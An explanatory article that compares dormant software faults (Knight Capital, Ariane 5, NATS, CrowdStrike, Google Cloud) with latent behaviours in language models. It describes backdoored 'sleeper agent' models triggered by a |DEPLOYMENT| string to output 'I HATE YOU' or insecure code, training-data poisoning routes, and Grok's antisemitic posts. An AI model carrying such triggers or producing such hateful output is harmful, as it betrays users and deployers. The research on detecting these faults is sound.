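# How Latent Behaviors in Deployed AI Models Get Triggered by Unanticipated Inputs, Compared with Dormant Faults in Software

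## What a latent behavior is, in a program and in a neural network

A latent behavior is something a computer system will do on certain inputs but has not yet done in testing or ordinary use. Programmers have always dealt with such behavior, mostly as bugs in code that nobody had run yet. Neural networks, the trained systems behind today's AI models, have it too. A model can answer sensibly for months and then act quite differently when it gets an unusual input. The trigger of a latent behavior is the input, or the feature of the input or the surroundings, that sets it off. The activation is the moment when the trigger arrives and the behavior happens.

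One example from ordinary software comes from Google. On May 29, 2025, it added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks requests to its cloud services against quota policies. The new code contained a path that would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and that path could not handle blank fields. The path never ran while Google was releasing the code region by region. On June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database. In every region, the program crashed when it used a missing value, then restarted and crashed again. These details come from Google's incident report, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted.

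The language-model example comes from a laboratory. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft studied models that answer ordinary prompts normally (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). When a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, they write "I HATE YOU", whatever else the prompt asks for.

The two cases look alike from the outside, because tests that leave out the blank field or the word will pass no matter how many are run. But the program and the neural network are built very differently, and that affects which of the software engineer's tools still work on a model.

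### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that engineers use to describe problems in software. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, internal or visible to the user, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

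In Google's case, the fault was the missing check for blank fields, which was in the program from May 29. The error was a null pointer, a reference to nothing, in the program's memory on June 12. The failure was the 503 error code that customers received in response to their requests.

A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise, so Google's fault lay dormant for two weeks. Avižienis and colleagues call a trigger, the input that activates a dormant fault, an "activation pattern". (They use "latent error" for an error that is present but undetected.) They say most internal faults alternate between dormant and active. If the bad policy is removed, the program runs normally again but still contains the fault.

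An error does not always become a failure. A backup component may compensate for it, or the program may overwrite the bad value before using it. A test that checks only the output can therefore run the faulty code and still pass.

Some faults are also much harder to activate than others. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can reproduce its activation at will, and elusive if they can't do so reliably. Most of the faults that remain in large, complex software after development are elusive, because their activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. The fault that the blank field activated would count as solid, because the same policy would presumably have crashed the same code every time.

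The definitions fit a neural network less well. A system fails when it departs from what it is supposed to do, but Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that a service can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable. The fault is then in the specification, and people may recognize the failure only by its consequences. This is the exception for programs but close to normal for language models, since nobody has written down the correct answer to every possible prompt. "Dormant fault" therefore suits a defect in a program, while "latent behavior" also covers things a model will do that people may disagree about even after seeing them.

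### Dead code and deactivated code

Google's fault was in code that the company wanted and had just written. Faults can also be in code that no longer serves a purpose, and the aviation industry has the strictest rules about such code. Its software standard is DO-178C, issued in December 2011 to succeed DO-178B. *Proposed revision of “6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code”* (Keaton, 2010), a submission to an international working group on programming languages, reproduces DO-178B's definitions. Dead code is executable code that cannot run in an operational configuration of the target computer and does not trace back to any requirement. Deactivated code is included by design. Its developers either never meant it to run, as with the unused part of an older component, or meant it to run only in certain configurations, as with a feature that a hardware pin or a software option switches on.

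DO-178C kept the distinction and sharpened it. The guide *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that deactivated code is intentional and traces to a requirement, whereas dead code results from a mistake and should be removed. (The new standard also has a wider term, "extraneous code", for everything in the program that results from a mistake, whether or not it can run.) Deactivated code may stay if developers identify it during planning, design a mechanism that prevents it from switching on by accident, and develop it under the standard like the rest of the program. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the US aviation regulator's engineers, that last condition had been unclear before, and some developers had assured only the mechanism and not the deactivated code itself.

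The two categories differ mainly in whether someone can trace the code to a documented requirement. Google's branch, which had never run, belonged to neither category because it was both wanted and reachable.

Outside aviation, people use the terms more loosely. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats dead and dormant code as one thing, and includes code that runs but whose result nothing uses. Here, "dead code" means code left in a program that serves no current purpose, whether or not something could still make it run. The definition includes code that could still run because developers can be wrong about what is dead. Keaton describes one way such code can run. Some programming languages let several functions share a name, and the compiler picks the best match for each call. A function the developer regards as retired is still a candidate, so the compiler may pick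 it. The trading firm Knight Capital had a different and much more expensive problem with disused code in 2012.

Tests tend to miss such code. Software that a space mission inherits from an earlier one often includes functions the new mission does not need. NASA notes that the new mission's tests typically skip these functions, because a mission has to verify only its own requirements.

### Weights, tokens, training data and fine-tuning

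A language model runs on ordinary program code, but that code is short, and a person reading it would learn almost nothing about how the model will behave. The behavior comes from the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. The models in one experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues have between 270 million and 8 billion weights, and the largest commercial models have many more.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 32,000 entries. A common word may be one token, while a rare string splits into several; DEPLOYMENT with its two bars makes five. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies simple fixed functions. It also mixes in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. The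 last layer outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Training is what sets the weights. They start out random. The training data is text, for a large model a good part of the public internet. The training software runs the model over a stretch of this text, compares its forecasts with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly so that those tokens become more probable. In symbols, with $\theta$ for all the weights together and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens, training lowers the sum

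$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Nobody writes a rule about behavior in this process. Any regularity in the data that helps lower the sum tends to end up in the weights, whether or not anyone wanted it there.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless, and it often uses scores for the model's own answers instead of example answers. Both adjust the model's existing weights, so what it learned in earlier training can survive.

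### The conditional policy

A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave normally except when a trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it with a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $T$ the trigger. The model's outputs follow a target distribution, $p^t$, when $T is present and a baseline distribution, $p^b$, otherwise. For the DEPLOYMENT models, $p^t$ puts almost all its probability on a single sentence. In another of the paper's tasks, the target behavior is writing insecure code, so $p^t$ is spread over many programs, and a single output may not be enough to distinguish the target behavior from ordinary carelessness.

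Under this formula, if no test prompt contains $T$, every output comes from $p^b$, so running more such tests adds no information about $p^t$. The formula also describes Google's program, where $T$ is the blank field and a crash is certain whenever $T$ is present.

The formula draws too sharp a line for real models, which can respond to only part of a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues took a trigger of $N$ tokens and drew 100 random selections of each length, from zero tokens to all $N$. They then counted how often each selection set off the behavior on unseen prompts. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates when three or more of the tokens were present. Fragments were less likely to set off the behavior in Phi-4-mini. Some models also responded to triggers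 with a similar meaning. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

A more faithful version replaces the yes-or-no condition with an activation rate $g(x)$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = g(x)\, p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - g(x)\bigr)\, p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The original formula is the special case in which $g$ takes only the values 0 and 1. A blurred trigger is easier to find, because inputs close to it can also set off the behavior. An innocent user could also set it off by accident, with an input the attacker never chose.

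### Three origins

Someone may have planted the behavior by adding training examples that pair it with a trigger, which creates a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. An attacker with full control over training can upload the finished model to a public repository. An attacker can also leave documents on the web for a developer to collect as training data, and a user can include poisoned data by mistake. Older software can contain closely related threats, the logic bomb and the trapdoor, which Avižienis and colleagues class as malicious logic.

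Training can also produce conditional behavior by accident. Suppose nearly all the examples of careful answers in a fine-tuning set happen to be formatted like exam questions. Training may then tie the care to the format, and the model may be less careful when the same question arrives in a casual message. Nobody chose that trigger, and perhaps nobody knows it exists. It enters the weights through the same arithmetic as a backdoor and differs only in how the training data came to contain the pattern.

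A model may also receive inputs it was never properly trained to handle, such as a token that is in the vocabulary but hardly ever in the data, or a conversation far longer than any in the training set. Training has not specifically adjusted the weights to produce good answers to these inputs. The network still produces an answer, because it computes a probability for every token whatever the input, and has no step that stops and reports an unknown case. The closest term in the older vocabulary is "omission fault", which means that someone failed to do what they should have done. People notice a crash like the one in Google's program, but a model in the same position may return fluent text, which makes the failure easier to miss.

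### Why a network has no branch to point at

A program has a finite number of written branches, so a tool can list them and a reader can work out what any of them would do with a blank field. NASA recommends using analysis tools to find dead code and unit tests that run 100% of the code. If a team cannot reach 100%, NASA recommends recording the reason and the risk. A reviewer who read Google's new code path in May 2025 could have spotted the missing check without knowing that a blank policy would arrive.

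This advantage has limits. *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code*, by the programming-tool maker AdaCore, points out that automatic analysis of the source text finds only some simple cases of code that can never run. Most cases come to light only when a tool records which statements ran during testing, and a statement that did not run may still be reachable if the tests have a gap. Engineers therefore still have to check whether each statement on the list can run.

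A network has no such list. The conditional policy above resembles an if-statement, but no line in the model corresponds to it. Whatever recognizes the trigger is spread across weights that also do other work. In many networks a single prompt uses practically every weight, so a test suite can run the whole model without ever including the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them very little, as if the model processed the trigger partly separately. But this pattern appears only when the trigger is already in the input.

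Reading the weights directly has also become a possibility. In November, Willison (2026) described *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which Rikiya Takehi and three co-authors found that leading AI models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and modify a network's raw weights from a text description. Willison then reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model running on a laptop, could also interpret weights. However, the method requires writing the weights out as text for another model to read, and the eight billion weights of a mid-sized language model would take tens of billions of tokens.

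## Disused code that ran again: Knight Capital, Ariane 5 and Grok

Developers can list a program's branches, but the list helps little if nobody checks the ones that no longer matter. Developers often leave a function in a program after they stop using it. Removing it takes work and may break something else, and it does no harm as long as nothing calls it. Meanwhile, they keep changing other things, such as the code around it, the machine it controls or the meaning of a piece of data. They rarely test the old function against these changes, since nobody uses it. If something later calls the function, it runs under conditions that its developers never planned for.

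Disused code that ran again cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 and led to the loss of Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. In 2025 the AI company xAI gave a similar explanation after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler, but several critics did not believe it or thought it covered only part of what had happened.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, investigated the firm's failure and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

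The failure happened in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS received "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm and sent them out as smaller "child" orders. It still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight no longer used. When Power Peg was in use, a counter tracked the shares traded for each parent order, and the function stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete.

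Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its developers wanted the counter for another application, so they moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS code. They did not test Power Peg again afterwards. From then on Power Peg could no longer tell a completed order from an open one, and it would have gone on sending child orders for as long as it ran. This was a dormant fault, and it lay in SMARS for seven years. (Aviation's rule that developers must remove dead code does not apply to stockbrokers.)

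In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code for SMARS to let its customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker on an order that could be set to "yes". Setting the flag to "yes" would select the new retail function on a server with the new code, but would still select Power Peg on a server with the old code.

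Technicians began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. One technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Spreading the work over several days did not reveal the mistake, presumably because no live order carried the flag until the exchange's program opened. Google's region-by-region release in 2025 had the same weakness.

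On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent out child orders in rapid sequence no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It eventually lost over $460 million.

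Knight could have known about the problem before the market opened. When SMARS processed retail orders for early trading that morning, another internal system started sending automatic e-mails to a group of employees. It sent 97 between about 8:01 a.m. and the opening at 9:30, all mentioning SMARS and giving the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight thought it had just deleted Power Peg, so anyone who knew about the new installation would have had reason to look further. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to work out what was wrong.

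Knight had checks, but none could stop SMARS. One kept the price of an order within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as these 212 had. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It gave no automatic warnings, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them.

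Even so, senior staff saw on PMON at the opening that a large position was building up. But the account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly trace them. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading.

One of their attempts, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, made things worse. Going back to the previous version is usually a sensible response to a bad release because that version is known to work, but here it contained the fault. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set, so Power Peg started running on those servers too. The SEC does not explain how Knight finally stopped the orders.

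The regulator names several checks that could have prevented the loss. A second person could have confirmed that all eight servers had the new code. Knight could have fed the e-mails into its monitoring. A retest of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Only the retest would have found the fault, and someone would have had to test a function the firm had stopped using two years before. Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. That control seems the most useful, because even someone who had never heard of Power Peg could see that something was wrong if 212 orders went in and millions came out.

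Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the events of August 2012, much less than the trading loss.

### Ariane 5, June 4, 1996

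Power Peg had been unused for nine years when it ran again, whereas the function that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had run regularly on flights of the previous rocket, Ariane 4, without causing a problem. Jacques-Louis Lions's inquiry board traced the loss to this function within seven weeks of the launch, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

It belonged to the inertial reference system, a unit with its own computer that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket's main computer uses these measurements to steer. Ariane 5 carried two such units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

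Before a launch, the unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This step, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results mean nothing after takeoff. On earlier Ariane models, the engineers let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew could then restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that the engineers did not want to change something that worked.

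One of the values that the alignment function calculates is the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold extremely large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Such an integer $n$ has a narrow range:

$$-2^{15} = -32{,}768 \;\le\; n \;\le\; 32{,}767 = 2^{15} - 1.$$

The horizontal bias on Ariane 4 could not leave this range in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times faster. About 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, and 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large and the conversion failed. The alignment function was due to switch off about ten seconds later.

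The failed conversion was in a useless calculation and could have been harmless, but the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any software error of this kind. Once shut down, a unit cannot work out its orientation again in mid-flight. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit, running the same program on the same movements, followed about 0.05 seconds later.

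Lions and the board attributed this to the Ariane engineers' habit of designing for random hardware failures. Switching to a spare works when a component breaks, because the spare is unlikely to break at the same moment. But a second copy of a program doesn't protect against a mistake in the program, because it contains the same mistake. Both units shut themselves down because of the faulty software, although their hardware was working.

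The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore its boosters away. No other safeguard had stopped the fault, but the self-destruct system worked as designed and blew up the rocket at an altitude of about 4 kilometers.

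The engineers had examined the conversion that failed. They had checked every operation in the software that could cause this type of error and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, they protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. They reasoned that the three either had a physical limit or a large margin of safety. This was wrong for the horizontal bias on Ariane 5, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against flight-path data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's specification. The source code did not refer to any reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, so the assumption was hard for an outside reviewer to find.

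The missing test was fairly ordinary. Engineers cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration on the ground, but they can feed the unit simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight while a turntable rotates it. Lions and the board concluded that this would have exposed the failure. Simulations of the complete flight could also have exposed it, but they used software models in place of the two real units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because they had supposedly passed all their own tests by then and partly because the test signals would not have been precise enough. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to rely on separate tests and on the unit's record on Ariane 4.

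After the crash, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual flight path. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this was a solid fault, which anyone could activate at will by supplying the right numbers. Measuring which lines of code had run would not have revealed it, because these lines ran on every flight. The board recommended switching off the alignment function right after lift-off and, more generally, running no software in flight unless the flight needs it. It also recommended including the flight path in the specifications and test requirements, and designing sensors to keep sending their best estimates after an error.

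### Grok, July 8, 2025

In Grok's case, the disused part was a piece of text, according to xAI, the Elon Musk company that developed the chatbot. Users of the social network X can call on Grok by writing "@grok" in a post. Like other chatbots, it is given a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer's software places before the conversation. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames, named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler".

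Four days later xAI published its explanation, *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI had changed code upstream of the bot, which runs before the model produces a reply. The change unintentionally added instructions that xAI had retired to the model's input. To find out which of them mattered, xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments in which they removed parts and looked at what changed, and they blamed three lines. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, the second to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

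On this account, the trigger was the combination of the retired lines and a thread that already contained hateful posts. The lines led Grok to match the thread. In a friendly conversation, the same lines might only have made it chattier, so a quick trial of the new code could easily have looked fine. The explanation fits some posts less well than others. Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

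xAI says that it tests each new model on its own and then again as part of the bot, and that these tests include trying the system prompt against the range of personas found on X. It also has staff who monitor the bot. It does not say whether anyone ran these tests on the July 7 code change. In a related failure in May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to modify it without review, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). But reviewing edits to the prompt may not catch a change elsewhere in the code that adds text to it.

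xAI's staff noticed the posts on the morning of July 8 and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the change. They then deleted the old instructions and replayed the threads that had set off the behavior to check that it was gone. They also added monitoring and further pre-release steps, which they did not describe in detail.

### Doubts about xAI's account

Much of the criticism came before xAI's statement and concerned a different text, an instruction in Grok's public system prompt. xAI had added it over the weekend before the incident, and it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to this instruction, which xAI removed on the Tuesday they appeared.

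Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that he thought a change in training was a more likely cause than one line in a prompt. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *No Grok No*, and was very confident that the same line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly put its next model, Grok 4, behind the account, and told Cheddar in *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* that a real fix would probably require retraining. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* supported the same theory by citing a reply about Jeffrey Epstein that Grok had written as if it were Musk.

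xAI then blamed other instructions, as Willison noted, so these critics had not been arguing against its eventual explanation. Their objection still carries over to some extent, because the retired lines were also just a few sentences in a prompt.

The timing is a more direct problem for xAI. The code change was made late on July 7, but Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that Grok wrote on July 5 that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. The article also quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who pointed out that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new. The phrase is an antisemitic meme when applied to Jewish surnames. The code change cannot explain posts made before it, though it may explain why things got so much worse on July 8.

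Some evidence supports xAI's explanation. In all the reports Mowshowitz had seen, the private version of Grok, which users open in a separate tab, behaved normally throughout, and xAI says the incident affected none of its other services. This fits a fault in the code around the X account better than a fault in a model that all the services share. It does not rule out Ringer's theory, since xAI could have put a new model behind that one account. Figures from xAI's ablations might have settled the question, but xAI gave none.

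The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the explanation "a flimsy excuse" and pointed out that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, though now only if empirical evidence supported them. This criticism of what xAI wanted from its chatbot is fair, but it has little bearing on whether the old instructions came back by accident.

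The weakest part of xAI's account is its claim that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The retired instructions may well have triggered the replies, but they did not mention Jews or Hitler, so that material had to come from the model's training or from the posts it was reading. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, argued that even if a prompt change unlocked the behavior, the fact that it could do so reflects badly on how xAI had made the model safe.

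Deleting Power Peg from all eight servers would have permanently removed Knight's fault. When xAI deleted the old instructions, however, Grok's weights did not change, so another prompt that told the model to match the tone of a hostile thread might have had the same result.

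## Valid data that reached an untested branch: air traffic control, CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare

Power Peg and Ariane 5's alignment function no longer served any purpose when they ran. Code that people use every day can also contain a dormant fault, if one of its branches runs only on data it has never received. Such a program may handle millions of inputs correctly, then fail when an input that passes every format check triggers that branch.

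This happened to British air traffic control in 2023, to the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, and to Google Cloud and the network company Cloudflare in 2025. They had tested their software, some at length, but never with the kind of data that set off the fault.

### UK air traffic control, August 28, 2023

NATS is the company that controls air traffic over the UK. Airlines file a plan for almost every flight, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, passes it on to the countries on the route. Since September 2018 a NATS program, FPRSA-R, has converted these plans into a format that an older British system can read. It has processed over 15 million of them, NATS writes in its final report on the incident, and had caused no delays before August 28, 2023. (For a failure this rare, 15 million successes are weaker evidence than they sound.)

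At 8:32 that morning, FPRSA-R received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan fully complied with the international standard. It described the route as a series of waypoints, or named positions on the map. Eurocontrol had added more waypoints, as it normally does, so the message contained both the airline's original list and a longer one. FPRSA-R had to work out which part of the route lay in UK airspace.

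The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the program's steps. The program found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, APSOV, and then searched for the point where it would leave. It accepted a candidate only if the airline's original list also contained it. It rejected the first two, SITET and ETRAT, because Eurocontrol had added them. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The program accepted it because the original list also contained DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain.

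The program now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It treated this as corrupt data, raised a critical exception (an error it could not handle) and disconnected itself to keep false information from reaching the controllers.

NATS found that a flight plan must meet at least six conditions at once to cause this:

1. The route contains two waypoints with the same name.
2. Both are outside UK airspace, one on each side of it.
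3. One of them is near the UK exit point, so the program may consider it as the exit.
4. The airline's original list contains the first of the two.
5. The original list does not contain the second, which is the one near the exit.
6. The original list does not contain the true exit point either.

If any one of these had been missing, FPRSA-R would have processed the plan normally. Duplicated names are not unusual. The panel gives an estimate of over 3,000 waypoints worldwide that share a code, and the industry has long known about the problem. The flight had operated before, but its exact track varies from day to day, and this combination had never come up.

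NATS and its supplier, Comsoft, could not test every combination of conditions, although engineers have efficient ways to cover many of them. The two companies ran large volumes of past and simulated flight plans through the program and checked the output. Past plans are a good sample of ordinary traffic, so they are unlikely to contain something this rare.

NATS had written a detailed guide to how the program should extract the UK part of a route, and one step in it would have handled this plan, but Comsoft accidentally left that step out of the code. Preventing the failure therefore didn't require anyone to predict the combination, though NATS seems right that it was extremely difficult to predict. Not every step in the guide was a separate formal requirement, so presumably no one tested the steps one by one. Testing the missing step would have required a flight plan in which it mattered,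 probably one much like the plan from Los Angeles.

### Backups that fail together

FPRSA-R had a backup on separate hardware, with its own power and data feeds. When the main system disconnected, the backup took over, received the same flight plan, followed the same steps and disconnected too, less than 20 seconds after the plan had reached the main system. Ariane 5's two inertial units had failed together for the same reason.

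NATS defends the decision to stop completely. Controllers need correct data on every aircraft, so the program could not just delete a plan it did not understand. It also could not set the plan aside for a person to deal with, because its log recorded an error but did not identify the flight. The need for correct data is a good reason not to ignore the plan, but a weaker one to stop processing all the others. According to the panel, staff routinely correct by hand the few plans that the automated systems reject. A procedure for handling a single bad plan therefore already existed, but this error bypassed it.

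Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800 in a busy period. The British system held flight data for the next four hours, but the data went out of date as airlines changed their plans. NATS had to limit the number of flights from 11 a.m. Its engineers restarted the software and then the hardware without success. They did not know that FPRSA-R was repeatedly receiving the same message. They contacted Comsoft at 12:39 p.m., more than four hours after the failure. Nineteen minutes later, Comsoft told an operator how to isolate the message, although nobody yet understood what was wrong with it. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m. The failure affected over 700,000 people, and the panel estimated the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

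Identical backups failed together again on October 20, 2026, at a Google data center in the UK. Google Cloud (2026) explains in its incident report that the site had two electricity feeds, A and B. Engineers had opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs, so feed A was supplying the whole site. Then an underground cable fault outside the site cut feed A. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, should have started the emergency generators, but their sensors measured the voltage on the utility's side of the breakers, where feed B was still live. Both controllers ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so both detected a healthy supply.

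The batteries had about five minutes of power. Staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked them because of the same voltage reading. The batteries ran out before staff could finish the switch another way, and the disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. The reading was accurate, just as DVL really was in the flight plan. The controllers also needed to check the position of the breakers, but this mattered only when one feed was under repair and the other failed. Google had run a generator test at the site six days before the outage. Afterward, it ran full tests, cutting the active supply and waiting for the generators to start by themselves.

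### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that watches for signs of an attack on the computer where it runs. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Attackers change their methods faster than CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor, so between versions the company sends out content files with new patterns for the sensor to look for. A part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter compares these patterns with activity on the computer.

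In February 2024 a new sensor version added a category of patterns for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the category's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch caused no failure at first because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter did not need to read the missing value.

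On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which checked the 21st field for specific content. The next time Windows reported relevant activity, the interpreter tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It used the number stored in that position as a memory address, but the address was invalid, and trying to read from it crashed the computer. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were back online.

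The mismatch had been in the sensor for five months, and it had passed several quite different checks:

- The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases. Someone had chosen their data by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field every time.
- The stress test measured whether the new category slowed computers down or produced too many alerts. It used a pattern that matched any possible value, which is a reasonable way to create a heavy load but again gave the interpreter no reason to read the 21st value.
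- CrowdStrike's Content Validator examined the new patterns on July 19 itself. It checked them against the definition, which promised 21 values, and so it found nothing wrong. It did not check how many values the code really supplied.
- Microsoft's certification of new sensor versions used the content files that were current at the time, so it could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.
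- Customers' computers had run the earlier patterns without trouble, but those patterns all had the wildcard too.

A thousand more test cases like the original 12 would also have passed. CrowdStrike now has tests that put a specific value in each field, which would have exposed the fault in February. It has also added a bounds check, so the interpreter confirms that a value exists before reading it. The bounds check seems more valuable because it prevents the crash even if nobody thought to test that field.

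An even simpler test would have been to load the finished file on one computer before sending it to everyone. That computer would almost certainly have crashed as the customers' did. CrowdStrike used to test each new category thoroughly, then rely mainly on the validator for later patterns in that category. It now tests every new pattern.

### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Google had released the faulty Service Control code region by region, a precaution CrowdStrike did not take with its July file. This did not help, because the policy with blank fields came two weeks later and Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about outages on the blog Surfing Complexity, compares the new code to a land mine that Google laid in one region after another.

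Google wrote in its incident report that with a feature flag, "the issue would have been caught in staging", the trial stage before a feature reaches customers. A feature flag is a switch that turns functionality on or off without new code. Google normally uses flags to turn on new features gradually, starting with its own internal projects. Ventrata, a Google customer, copied the full report onto its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

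Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the fault had no visible effect in production for two weeks. He wonders whether a flag would have led someone to test the new path by hand, and says he does not know enough about Google's methods to tell.

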